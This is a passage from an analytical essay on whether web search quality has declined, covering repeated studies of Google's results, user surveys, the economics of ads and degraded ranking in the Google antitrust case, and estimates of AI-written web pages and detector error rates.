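The second set of repeated searches is much larger and covers very different queries. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They mainly studied data voids, which are queries with few reliable pages, and the warnings that Google sometimes places above the results for them. They took the queries from social media posts that linked to a search, often to persuade readers to look something up themselves.

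They scored the reliability of the sites on the first page of results for each query, using a scale from 0 to 1 developed by earlier researchers. The average rose from 0.782 in the first round to 0.792 in the third. When they compared each query's scores across rounds, the gain was about half as large, and the scores of individual queries rose or fell by far more than that. The share of queries with a clearly unreliable page of results, meaning an average score of 0.5 or less, fell from 0.83% to 0.72% to 0.63%. These improvements are small, and they came during a period when Google completed three broad "core" updates and two updates against spam.

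Only about a third of the pages that Google returned for a query in one round were still in its results five months later. A searcher who repeated an old query could easily have felt that Google had gotten worse, even though the new sites were on average no less reliable.

The reliability scores apply to whole sites, so a careless list of headphones on a respected newspaper's site gets the newspaper's high score. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were probably the most common type of newcomer among the sites that appeared most often, and they suspected that many made money from a separate, low-quality review section. Robertson and colleagues' average score could stay the same while such pages multiplied. They also say that their queries, which people posted between 2006 and 2023, do not represent what Google's users normally search for.

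A second method found no steady trend. The team trained a model on the pages where Google had shown a low-quality warning, then used it to find similar pages without one. It flagged 1.16% of results pages in the first round, 0.44% in the second and 0.72% in the third. Google's own warnings would have been a worse measure. They appeared on 0.021% of queries in October 2023 and on none in September 2024, but Google had apparently stopped showing them even though many of the queries that had once triggered them still led to unreliable sites.

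Programmers have complained about search for years. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compares search engines on 1,467 programming queries, but all the results come from October 2023, so they can't show whether search got worse. The researchers typed "python how to" into Google's autocomplete, followed by every two-letter combination, and kept the suggestions, such as "python how to flatten a list". They then checked how high Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers, appeared in the results. Its average position was 1.9 on Bing, 2.8 on Google and 3.6 on Apple Search, the search function built into iPhones and Macs. Bing put it first for 61% of the queries and Google for 19%.

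Whether that makes Bing better depends on whether Stack Overflow has the best answer. For a question as simple as how to round down a number, a clear tutorial or Python's official documentation may serve just as well, but both count as failures under this measure. The official documentation was the most common top result on Apple Search, which came last. Apple's score also depends on the researchers' choice to enter a 4 whenever Stack Overflow was missing from the three results that Apple Search shows.

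Their second measure was how many outside domains track visitors to the top result, and Bing did best on that too, averaging 12.1 to Google's 13.2. But Stack Overflow has few trackers, so an engine that often puts it first will tend to do well on both measures. The researchers suspect that SEO has filled Google's results with cluttered coding sites, but they have no results from an earlier year to show that this is a change.

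### Do readers think less of optimised pages?

Unlike these teams, Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022), in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, asked ordinary readers to judge pages of health information. In 2021 they took Google's results for 15 queries about well-known diseases and used software to separate pages with clear signs of SEO from pages with none. They then asked 50 members of the public and 11 medical librarians to rate 100 pages of each kind from 0 to 100 on qualities such as trustworthiness, expertise and relevance.

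Readers rated the pages without SEO higher for expertise. The public gave them an average of 75.8, against 69.7 for the optimised pages, and the librarians gave 77.0 and 67.1. Yet the optimised pages ranked higher in Google, at an average of 35th place against 41st. This fits the complaint that SEO can lift weaker pages above better ones, although few searchers look as far down as 35th place.

The result is fragile because expertise was the only one of seven qualities with a statistically significant difference, and only narrowly (p = 0.044, against the usual threshold of 0.05). If there were no real differences and the seven tests were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about 30% of the time. The librarians rated the two kinds of page almost equally for accuracy, at 71.0 without SEO and 69.4 with it. Participants may also have been responding to the publisher, because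 the software treated every news site as optimised, while 39% of the pages it classed as having no SEO came from clinics and doctors' offices. Schultheiß and colleagues did not repeat the ratings later, so their study does not show whether optimised pages have become more common or more misleading.

### Google's lead over Bing

Human raters have compared Google with its rivals many times, and Google has usually won. Besides the American tests described earlier, the UK government received 25 sets of British ratings from 2019. Google beat Bing in all of them, by 8.5 points on average and by 10 in the most recent. In the latest American test the gap was 8.1 points, slightly above the average for the American series.

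Google's growing lead over Bing could mean that Google improved, that Google stayed the same while Bing got worse, or that both declined and Bing declined faster. The published figures give only the difference between the two engines, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Google has the separate scores for each year but has not released them as a series.

The size of Google's lead over Bing also depends on the query. Dirk Lewandowski, one of the researchers on the health study, tested both engines in 2011 on 2,000 German queries. When people wanted a particular website, Google put the right one first 95.3% of the time and Bing 76.6%. When they wanted information on a topic, the two were nearly equal. Google had far less affiliate spam than Bing in 2022 and 2023, but Bing ranked Stack Overflow higher. Someone who searches mostly for programming help could therefore have good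 reason to think Google was the worse engine, even when its overall lead was large.

### What users say

Surveys cover a longer period than any of these tests. Pew Research Center (2012) asked American search users how the quality of results had changed, and 55% said it had got better, while 4% said worse. YouGov (2023) asked 45,450 American adults whether search engines had become better or worse in the past year at providing the information they wanted. Assuming that the published answers run from better to worse, 46% said better, 32% saw no change and 16% said worse. The answers are not strictly comparable because the questions cover different spans of time, but complaints had become more common, though they were still a minority view.

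On the same day, YouGov asked whether search engines had changed the share of results that are sponsored, and 60% thought it had increased while 5% thought it had fallen. Many people must therefore have thought that search had more ads but had not got worse.

Newer survey answers are more negative. According to Isarta's *The Future of the Internet?*, 42% of about 2,000 American adults surveyed for the publisher Vox Media said that search engines like Google were becoming less useful. Two-thirds said that the quality of information was deteriorating, which could refer to the web as a whole. Two Cents Insights ran the survey in December, according to Search Engine Land. Vox Media competes for readers with the platforms covered in the survey, and the summary of its findings describes an opening for "disruptive entrants".

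People who work in technology seem far more dissatisfied with web search than the public. When Dan Luu asked his followers on Mastodon to compare Google with ten years earlier, 82% said it was significantly worse and 2% significantly better. The respondents chose to answer, and many probably followed him because they shared his interests. People in technology may also search for different things than the public does, or remember more clearly what search used to do. Journalists and programmers write much of what the public reads about search quality, which may help explain why decline sounds like a settled fact.

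The longest series with a published method comes from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a company that emails randomly chosen customers and scores their satisfaction with businesses from 0 to 100. Google's score fell from a peak of 86 in 2008 and 2009 to a low of 75 in 2022, then partly recovered to 80 in 2023 and 81 in 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Survey*.

The index changes too quickly to be measuring search results alone. Quality Digest's *ACSI Study* (2010) reports that the score for search engines and portals fell by 7% in one year, mostly because of Google and long before the decline that most critics describe. ACSI's *Press Release Search and Social Media Study 2022-2023* (2023) reports that Google's score rose by 7% in 2023, but so did Bing's and AOL's, while Facebook's rose by 8% and LinkedIn's by 10%. So many different services are unlikely to have improved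 this much in the same year. A change in the public's mood, or in who answered the survey emails, would better explain the increases.

Satisfaction also depends on more than the results. ACSI's *Press Release Search and Social Media Study 2024* (2024), based on 8,940 completed surveys about search engines and social media, lists loading speed and the mobile app among Google's advantages. ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* shows that customers' rating of search sites for the amount of advertising even improved, from 77 to 79. That page has no scores after 2024. ACSI's *Press Release AI Platforms Study 2026* (2026) gives AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini an overall score of 73, eight points below Google Search's last score, but the two surveys are two years apart.

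### Which queries and which years

The table sorts the evidence by type of query and includes only measurements that someone repeated over time.

| Type of query | Period with repeated measurements | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations | August 2022 to September 2023 | Affiliate spam eased on Google and Bing, with relapses between updates; wording became more repetitive |
| Searches shared on social media | October 2023 to September 2024 | Google's sites became very slightly more reliable |
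| Programming questions | None; one snapshot from 2023 | Unknown |
| Health | None; one snapshot from 2021 | Unknown |
| Recipes, travel and local services | None | Unknown |
| A random sample of Google's real queries | Google's internal ratings over many years | Upward, by Google's account; the yearly scores are not public |

The lack of data on recipes and local services is a serious gap, because such data would help separate the influence of advertising from the effect of a worse web. The gaps in time matter even more. No independent series covers 2015 to the summer of 2022, when most critics believe the decline took place, and none covers organic results after September 2024, as AI-written summaries spread across the results page and AI-written pages became cheap to produce. Bevendorff and colleagues published their code and data, but nobody seems to have repeated their searches over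 several years.

*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a continuing test, a shared exercise for researchers. Teams run their ranking software on successive snapshots of queries and pages from Qwant, a French search engine, to measure how much a program's performance drops when the web changes but the program stays the same. In the 2025 round, the drop was slight. The exercise helps show that a search engine can decline without anyone deciding to make it worse, but it does not track the engines people use, which their owners adjust constantly.

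The popular claim that Google's organic results were better ten years ago is therefore untested. The repeated measurements contradict only the narrower claim that affiliate spam and unreliable sites were steadily taking over Google's results between 2022 and 2024.

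## Whether more ads or worse results pay for a search company

Nobody can measure directly whether Google let its results get worse, because there is no record of them from before 2022, but it is easier to estimate whether doing so would have been profitable. Greed alone is a poor explanation for a decline if a search company loses a lot of money when it crowds its results page or neglects its ranking, but if it loses almost nothing, managers who need more revenue this quarter have little financial reason not to do so. Several companies have run experiments that help answer this question, and the antitrust case against Google made one of the most important public.

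### Searches times revenue per search

A search company's advertising revenue is the number of searches multiplied by the average revenue from each one:

revenue = searches × revenue per search

More ads should raise revenue per search, but they may put people off searching. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per search by 5%. The company comes out ahead as long as searches fall by less than about 4.8%, because 1.05 × 0.952 is almost exactly 1. More generally, if revenue per search rises by a fraction g and searches fall by a fraction l, total revenue rises when

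(1 + g) × (1 − l) > 1

For changes of a few per cent, this means roughly that g has to be larger than l.

The same calculation applies to worse organic results, though the gain is less obvious. The company could save money on engineers. It could also earn more per search, because someone who finds no useful organic results for "best headphones" may click an ad instead. For a while it might even get more searches, as people try again with different words, but it loses money once they give up or go elsewhere.

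Revenue is a fair stand-in for profit here because the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that answering one more query costs Google almost nothing. The main exception is the share of ad revenue that Google pays companies such as Apple for searches made through their products. When Google loses a search on an iPhone, it doesn't have to pay Apple that share. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, about 18% of Google's advertising revenue that year.

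Revenue per search is the number of ads on an average page, multiplied by the chance that a user clicks each one and by the price of a click. Users can change how they treat ads long after a company has added them, so the effect on revenue can also change over time. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work.

| | Ads per search | Chance of a click on each ad | Price per click | Revenue per search |
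|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 5.0% | $1 | $0.100 |
| First week with more ads | 4 | 3.5% | $1 | $0.140 |
| A year later | 4 | 2.4% | $1 | $0.096 |

In the first week, the company earns 40% more per search, so a week-long test would have led it to launch the change. A year later, it earns 4% less than it did at the start, because people have learned to skip the ads, although nobody has stopped searching.

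### How poor ads teach people to ignore ads

Google has measured this kind of learning. Google's Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described the method in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). Google showed one group of users a changed set of ads for a long period and a second group the usual ads, then showed both groups the same ads. If the first group still clicked less often than the second, those users must have learned something from the earlier ads.

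Hohnhold and colleagues found that people who had seen or clicked poor ads became less likely to click on ads in future, which they called ads blindness. Good ads, meaning those that were relevant to the query and led to a good page, had the opposite effect. Google used the findings to give ad quality more weight in its auction, where the β in the formula stands for a cost like this loss of future clicks. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by 50%, because it expected to earn at least as much in the long run.

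This is the best evidence that a search company's own interest can restrain it. Google removed half the ads from a page without any regulator telling it to. But before it ran the studies, it must have been showing about twice as many mobile ads as was good for its own business, so a company can annoy its users and lose money because its tests are too short. Self-interest also discourages irrelevant ads much more than it discourages four relevant ads that push the organic results off the screen. The cut didn't settle the matter inside Google, where Nick Fox was complaining about 2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries only four years after Hohnhold and colleagues published their results.

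### A search engine that lost searches when it showed fewer ads

Ads can also make people search more. An unnamed search engine tested this on 3.3 million users in the United States, showing some the usual results page and others a page with ads moved to less prominent positions. The users who saw less advertising used the engine less, and it earned less from them.

More prominent ads raised both revenue per search and the number of searches, so the trade-off described in the model did not arise. If that held everywhere, an ad-funded search company would not need to justify its ads.

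The most likely explanation is that people learned from ads about things the organic ranking had missed. A plumber who opened last month has few links from other sites and no history of clicks, so ranking software is unlikely to put the firm near the top, but the plumber can still buy an ad. Two other results support this explanation. The newest tenth of websites lost 10% of their traffic when the engine made ads less prominent, and searching fell most in states where ads were more informative about local businesses.

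A drop in searches can also mean that people found what they wanted sooner. That seems less likely here, because the drop was larger among people who also used other search engines. They could easily search elsewhere, and they seem to have done so.

The experiment has large gaps, though. Because of a coding error, the engine did not assign its frequent users to the groups at random, so the analysis leaves them out, even though they see the most ads. The page also had a column of ads on the right, a layout that is no longer typical. And the engine compared its usual ad load only with a lower one. People may miss three useful ads when they disappear and still resent six more. A company can therefore show too few ads for its users' good at one time and too many at another, so we can't tell from an experiment at one ad load whether Google shows too few or too many today.

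It helps to compare these users with people who put up with ads to get something else. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, divided almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an online music service, into nine groups that heard different numbers of ads. Those who heard more ads listened less, and some stopped listening altogether. People don't turn on music to hear ads, but someone who searches for "emergency plumber" may be glad to see one.

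Pandora kept listeners in the same experimental groups for 21 months and found them three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month experiment would have shown. Search users may respond differently from music listeners, but the result is a reason to distrust any short test of what users will tolerate.

### Labels on ads

A company can also raise revenue per search without adding ads, by making the existing ones harder to recognise. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) showed some people search results with the label "Paid Advertisement" instead of the labels search engines were using. These people clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored link" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ad". The clearer label made the most difference in commercial searches and among people with lower incomes, less education and little experience of the internet.

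A 25% fall means the vaguer label brought in a third more clicks than the clear one. Many of the people who made those extra clicks probably did not realise they were clicking on an ad, so they are unlikely to leave in protest. By the model's test, switching to the vaguer label is close to ideal for the company, since revenue per search rises and searches barely fall.

Two things reduce the gain. Advertisers pay for clicks because some lead to sales, so they will bid less if more clicks come from people who were looking for something else. A searcher who lands on a disappointing page may also learn to avoid the top of the results, which is the learning that Hohnhold and colleagues measured.

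Google has changed its ad labels repeatedly. In January 2020, it extended the black "Ad" label from mobile to desktop and put small site icons beside organic results, in the same position as the label on ads. Many users complained that they could no longer tell the two apart, and Google said it would experiment with the icons. It replaced "Ad" with "Sponsored" in 2022. In October 2025, it began to group text ads under one heading, "Sponsored results", which stays on the screen as the user scrolls, and added a button that hides the ads. Google has not published how any of these changes affected the number of clicks, so nobody outside the company can say how much each was worth.

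The latest change makes ads easier to recognise and avoid, so not every redesign has made ads less visible. The change came soon after a court ruled against Google, when the company had good reason to look considerate.

### Ad load since 2015

No public data series shows how many ads Google has put on its results pages each year, but the outline of one change is clear. In February 2016, Google stopped showing text ads in the right-hand column on desktop computers and began to allow a fourth text ad above the organic results for highly commercial searches. Although a page could now carry fewer ads in total, someone looking for headphones had to pass four text ads instead of three, as well as any shopping ads with photographs, to reach the first organic result.

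Any measure of ad load therefore needs to record where the ads are. A good measure would be the distance in pixels from the top of the screen to the first organic result, recorded every month for the same queries on the same phone. Old screenshots could supply part of the history, but they probably overrepresent pages with intrusive ads, because people tend to save screenshots of pages that annoy them.

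Google's revenue cannot show whether the company added more ads. Revenue more than tripled between 2014 and 2021. If the number of searches doubled in that time (Google does not publish the figure), revenue per search rose by about 55%. That could have happened because pages carried more ads, because users clicked more of them, or because each click cost more.

Higher ad prices are certainly part of the answer. The District Court found that Google had charged advertisers more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market. It also held that Google's exclusive deals with browser and phone companies had allowed it to degrade the ads it sold. So Google could raise revenue in a way searchers would never see on the page. Searchers may still have paid for it, because a headphone maker that pays more for each click will try to recover the money through its prices.

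This weakens the simplest version of the incentive argument, because a company under pressure to grow can charge advertisers more instead of making search worse. But there is no reason to think it would do only one of these.

### Amazon's sponsored results

Amazon earns money from sellers who pay for higher places in its search results, as Google does from advertisers, but it also earns money when a shopper buys something. If a shopper searches for a water bottle, sees a page of irrelevant products and gives up, Amazon loses a sale within minutes. That should make Amazon more careful about its results than Google, which earns nothing when someone finds a good organic result.

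In its complaint in *FTC v. Amazon*, the US Federal Trade Commission (2023) alleged that Amazon's executives internally called ads "defects" when they had little to do with what the shopper had typed. It also alleged that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told the executives to accept more of these ads because they brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales. Amazon disputes the commission's case, and a complaint gives only one side.

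The arithmetic is still plausible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 searches lead to 10 purchases and Amazon makes $5 on each, for a total of $50. If irrelevant ads reduce the purchases to 9.5 but bring in $6 from advertisers, Amazon makes $53.50. That is $3.50 more than before, even though one in 20 shoppers who would have bought something now buys nothing. Amazon's advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024, so the company had a lot to gain from such decisions.

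Sponsored results in online shops are also less likely than ordinary search ads to tell people anything new. In many shops, they sit among the organic results and look much like them, and the advertiser can't write its own message. The anonymous search engine's users searched more when ads were prominent, but that is no reason to expect the same of Amazon's customers.

If the commission is right, Amazon could see the damage in its own sales figures and went ahead anyway. That would matter for the argument about Google because it would show that better measurement does not protect users if the company decides the harm is worth the money.

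### The 2020 test of worse results

Google has run the most direct test of whether good organic results bring in revenue. For about three months in 2020, it deliberately degraded some of its large ranking components, including Navboost, which learns from past clicks, and the system that handles synonyms. It degraded them enough to lower the IS score, its internal measure of quality, by 1 point. The District Court compared this drop to losing twice the information on Wikipedia. Search revenue was 0.66% to 0.99% lower as a result.

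Google reported revenue of about $162 billion from search and some related services in 2022. The table applies the test results to that figure.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in revenue for 1 IS point | 0.66% | 0.99% |
| Loss per year on $162 billion | $1.07 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Loss after an 18% saving on payments to partners | $0.88 billion | $1.32 billion |

The real loss would be slightly smaller, since the $162 billion includes services such as Gmail and Google Maps. The last row assumes that Google's partners would bear their usual share.

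The court concluded that even a significant fall in quality would not cause "a significant loss of revenues". About a hundred pages later, it relied on the same test as evidence of Google's monopoly power, but there it wrote that Google "would not lose search revenue" if it made its results significantly worse. That goes beyond the court's own finding, as Google would lose more than a billion dollars a year.

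Ryan Moulton, the Google ranking engineer who disputed the court's reading of his work, objected that the effects are big. He and the court can disagree about the same percentage because they compare it with different things. An engineer who spends months on a change that improves results by a tiny amount would see 1% of Google's search revenue as enormous. A judge who wants to know whether competition stops a company from letting quality fall would see it as a small loss of revenue for a large fall in quality.

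According to the court, the $26 billion that Google paid its partners in 2021 was nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined, which puts those other costs at around $7 billion. One IS point was therefore worth between a seventh and a quarter of those other costs. On this evidence, simply neglecting the organic results would be a bad way to make money, because Google would profit from hiring any team of engineers that could raise the score by a point for less than $1 billion a year.

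But a manager may be choosing between good results and some other source of revenue. Suppose a new layout raises revenue per search by 3% and harms users as much as losing 1 IS point would. Based on the test, that harm would cost Google no more than 1% of its revenue, so the layout would still raise revenue by about 2%. The test suggests that Google has little reason to make its results worse if it gains nothing else, but that the lost revenue would do little to protect users when a harmful change brings in money another way.

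### How far the 2020 result can stretch

Pandu Nayak, the Google search executive, warned the court not to assume that Google's losses would grow in proportion to the fall in quality, because there might be "inflection points" beyond which it would lose a lot more traffic. The court cited this warning beside its finding but did not repeat it when using the test against Google.

The warning matters most for larger drops in quality. Google beat Bing by an average of 7.3 IS points in its American tests. If each point lost reduced revenue by the same amount, Google could fall to Bing's level and lose only 4.8% to 7.2% of its revenue, or about $8 billion to $12 billion a year. That is less than half of what it paid its partners in 2021. Either Google's lead in quality is worth surprisingly little to it, or each point lost starts to reduce revenue by more somewhere between 1 point and 7. Nobody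 has published a test that would show which is true, and it would be reckless for Google to run one.

There are other reasons to think the long-run loss from even 1 point would be larger than the test showed. Three months is a short time to change a habit, and Pandora's listeners took much longer to react fully. Journalists would also write about a permanent fall in quality, and rivals would advertise against it, neither of which happens when a company quietly runs an experiment.

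A loss of searches could also make the results even worse, since Google would have fewer clicks to learn from. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, tested how much this matters by retraining several of Google's ranking systems on about as much user data as Bing has, then having human raters judge the results. He concluded that the difference in data explained only 2.9% of the gap in quality between the two engines. The court gave his experiment little weight because Google had not used the finding outside the lawsuit and had needed years of data to design those systems. The dispute hardly matters for a 1% loss of searches, since Google would still have far more data than anyone else.

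The effect on users could also be larger than the revenue figure suggests. If people searched 2% less but clicked enough extra ads to raise revenue per search by 1%, Google's revenue would fall by only about 1%. The court reported the change in revenue but not the changes in the number of searches and revenue per search, so we can't tell from the test how many people gave up.

The court supported its conclusion with Google's admission that it changes its search engine without considering whether users will go to other specific search engines. The full statement is less damning, because Google said in the preceding sentence that it knew people would get their information from other providers if it did not satisfy them. A company could worry about disappointing users without checking what Bing is doing.

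Google has at times responded directly to competition from Bing. In 2017, it found that Bing was "dramatically faster" for certain popular queries. Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, and a quarter of Google's pages took more than three seconds to load. Google set up Project Folly to reduce the delay. Nayak testified that it worked, and the court recorded it as a success. Google's response is hard to reconcile with the idea that it could let quality decline without concern.

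### Why disappointed users stay

Worse results cost Google money only if people notice that they are worse and have a better search engine to switch to. Most people used Google on desktop computers even though the court found that Bing's results there were close to Google's in quality. On phones, it found that Bing was far behind.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users to find out why. They tested three explanations: that switching is a nuisance, that people misjudge how good other search engines are, and that they don't pay attention to which one they use.

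To test whether people stay with Google because switching is a nuisance, researchers made some users choose a search engine, so that staying with Google took as much effort as leaving it. Bing's share hardly rose. This weakens the case for choice screens, which some regulators favour and which ask the owner of a new phone or browser to pick a search engine. Google can also fairly point out that most people who had to choose still chose Google.

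They then paid some Google users to try Bing. After using it, they thought more highly of its quality than before, and many wanted to keep it when the payments stopped. To test the last explanation, the researchers changed some Google users' default to Bing. Many did not change it back, although they could have at any time. Some may have been happy with Bing, but in the revised version of the paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) regard the result as consistent with inattention.

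In a ProMarket summary of their work, the researchers explain that Google is better than Bing, but by less than people think. A search company with that reputation can get somewhat worse before users leave. If Google is only slightly ahead, a small fall in its quality could put it behind Bing while users still believe it is far ahead. They would have to try Bing to find out, and most of them have no reason to.

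This may explain why the 2020 test cost Google so little. The people in it had no other engine's results to compare with Google's, and they could easily blame bad results on the web or on their own search terms.

The researchers estimate that Bing's share would double if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort. Doubling a share of about 6% would still leave Google with more than 80% of American searches. This comparison is rough because the researchers studied desktop users, and Bing has a larger share on desktop. Mistaken beliefs, inattention and the effort of switching therefore keep some users with Google, but most would probably stay anyway.

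The experiment compared Google with Bing as they were at the time. It does not show what would happen if Google became much worse. Paying people to try something may also make them more generous towards it.

For product searches, Amazon looks like a stronger rival than Bing. In a 2020 study that Google's economist presented, 58% of people said they begin an online purchase on Amazon, and 25% on Google. Google regarded Amazon as a threat to its commercial queries, but it found that among its own users, members of loyalty schemes such as Amazon Prime made more Google searches than others. In 2018, Google calculated that Android users who were active on Amazon's app brought in an extra $2.31 each in search revenue.

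The court took this as evidence that the two services complement each other. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who shop a lot will naturally use both. A study would have to compare the same people with and without the app to learn whether Amazon takes searches from Google. Still, the studies give some reason to doubt that Google would quickly lose its most valuable searches to Amazon if its results for "best headphones" got a little worse.

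### The antitrust case in late 2026

The 2020 test became public because the US government and most of the states accused Google of protecting an illegal monopoly. In August 2024, the District Court ruled against Google on the main charge. It held that Google's payments for default placement had kept rivals from getting enough users to compete, especially on phones. In September 2025, it ordered Google to share some data with rivals and supply them with search results, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for defaults.

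Google filed a notice of appeal in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The parties jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not yet scheduled one when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. The ruling that Google broke the law therefore still stands in early December 2026, but the appeals court could overturn it.

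Google argues in its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) that it won the defaults by being better. Apple judged Bing "inferior" and bad at making money from ads, and Google already handled 80% of American searches in 2009, before any of the deals at issue. Google also says the court drew the market too narrowly by leaving out specialised sites such as Amazon. It wants the appeals judges to strike down the data-sharing order too, or at least to stop AI companies from benefiting from it.

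Even if those judges agreed with Moulton about the 2020 test, that would probably not decide the appeal. The District Court said the government had little direct evidence of monopoly power of this kind. The court relied mainly on Google's market share of nearly 90% and on the obstacles facing any new search engine, such as the billions of dollars needed to build one.

The part of the appeal that could most change Google's incentives concerns its payments to be the default search engine. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the Justice Department argues that the District Court used the wrong legal test when it refused to ban these payments. The states also ask for a ban. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes them as saying that without one, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's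 anticompetitive conduct".

A ban would not necessarily send users to Bing, since Apple could still choose Google without being paid. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that there was "no price" at which he would have accepted Microsoft's offer. But Apple's share of Google's revenue came to $20 billion in 2022, and under a ban it would no longer give up that money by choosing another search engine or building its own. Apple could then leave more easily if Google's results got worse. Most people never compare search engines, but a company choosing one for hundreds of millions of phones would, and Google could lose far more than 1% of its searches at once.

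## Whether the web itself has got worse

If good pages have become scarcer, even a perfect ranking system would return worse results. To test whether they have, researchers need to sample pages without using a search engine, because it would affect which pages they see. There seems to be no long-running record of how useful randomly sampled web pages were to readers. Researchers have instead measured the share of pages that AI wrote, which is easier to count.

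That share was close to zero until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI text can't explain why people were already complaining about search in 2019. Low-quality pages written by people might explain it, but they are much harder to count.

### How detectors recognise AI text

An AI detector estimates from the words alone whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram, a commercial detector with a free open version, was trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Famous texts are also predictable, so Binoculars can mistake them for AI text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for websites that consist mostly of AI text, and wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible.

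False positives matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sites are mostly AI text, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 60 of every 1,000 sites, and about one in six of those would be human work.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how common they are:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

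A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags as AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured this rate on pages archived before 2022, where almost any flag had to be a mistake. The open version of Pangram, set to flag only 1% of the human texts in a standard test, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A detector can therefore do much worse on real web pages than its test results suggest. The false positives clustered on particular sites, probably because page templates triggered them.

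In tests on fully AI-generated English text, the same detector caught about 72.5%. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, its raw count would overstate the share of AI text when that share is low and understate it when it is high. A raw count of 6% would mean that AI wrote only about 2% of the pages, while a raw count of 20% would mean almost 23%.

Detectors also fall behind new language models. The method from He and Govindan caught nearly all the test sites they made with the website builder Wix in 2025, but missed all 67 they made after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026. Pangram's commercial detector still recognised the new text, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Estimates for 2026 that rely on cheap detectors are therefore probably too low.

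### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay and colleagues made the broadest estimate. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month, and corrected for both kinds of detector error. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center project, used the same archive but included only English pages and reported the share that the detector flagged. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only newly published pages, taken from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covered only articles.

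| Study | What the researchers counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | about 35% |
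| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 that are mostly AI text | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI text, early 2026 | 50% |

Some of these figures differ because new pages are much more likely to contain AI text than old ones. Page age doesn't explain why two teams using the same archive and the same open detector got 33% and 10% for English pages a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text, which make up 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the team's figure from 33% to only about 19%.

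Detector errors don't seem to explain the rest. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector and got similar totals, according to the methodology of *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The difference may come from the text each team tested, since Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other text that surrounds an article. A cautious estimate is that AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages by the summer of 2026, and at least a third of recent ones.

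Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has risen faster since then, by about 8 percentage points a year. Both can be right, because if half of new articles are AI-generated, the AI share of all pages will keep rising as new pages join the old ones.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how many important sites link to them. In the least-linked group, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group. The two least-linked groups accounted for about four-fifths of the growth, but they also hold 70% of the pages. The share was about 6% on American government and university sites and almost 30% on .com sites.

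### Whether AI-written pages are worse

A shop owner who uses a chatbot to tidy up an accurate product description adds to the share of AI text on the web without making the web worse. To show a decline, researchers have to compare the quality of older and newer pages.

Dolezal and colleagues sampled web pages monthly from August 2022 to May 2025. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in each month's pages and the rate of false statements, although most Americans they surveyed believed that AI text was exposing them to more false information. AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were, by their measure, and about twice as positive in tone.

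The result on accuracy is reassuring but weak. A comparison of about 33 monthly averages could easily miss a modest rise in errors, especially if the errors were concentrated in areas like product reviews. The researchers also tested only the longest paragraph of each page, and a paragraph in a product review can be accurate even if its author never tried the product.

### Pages published and pages shown

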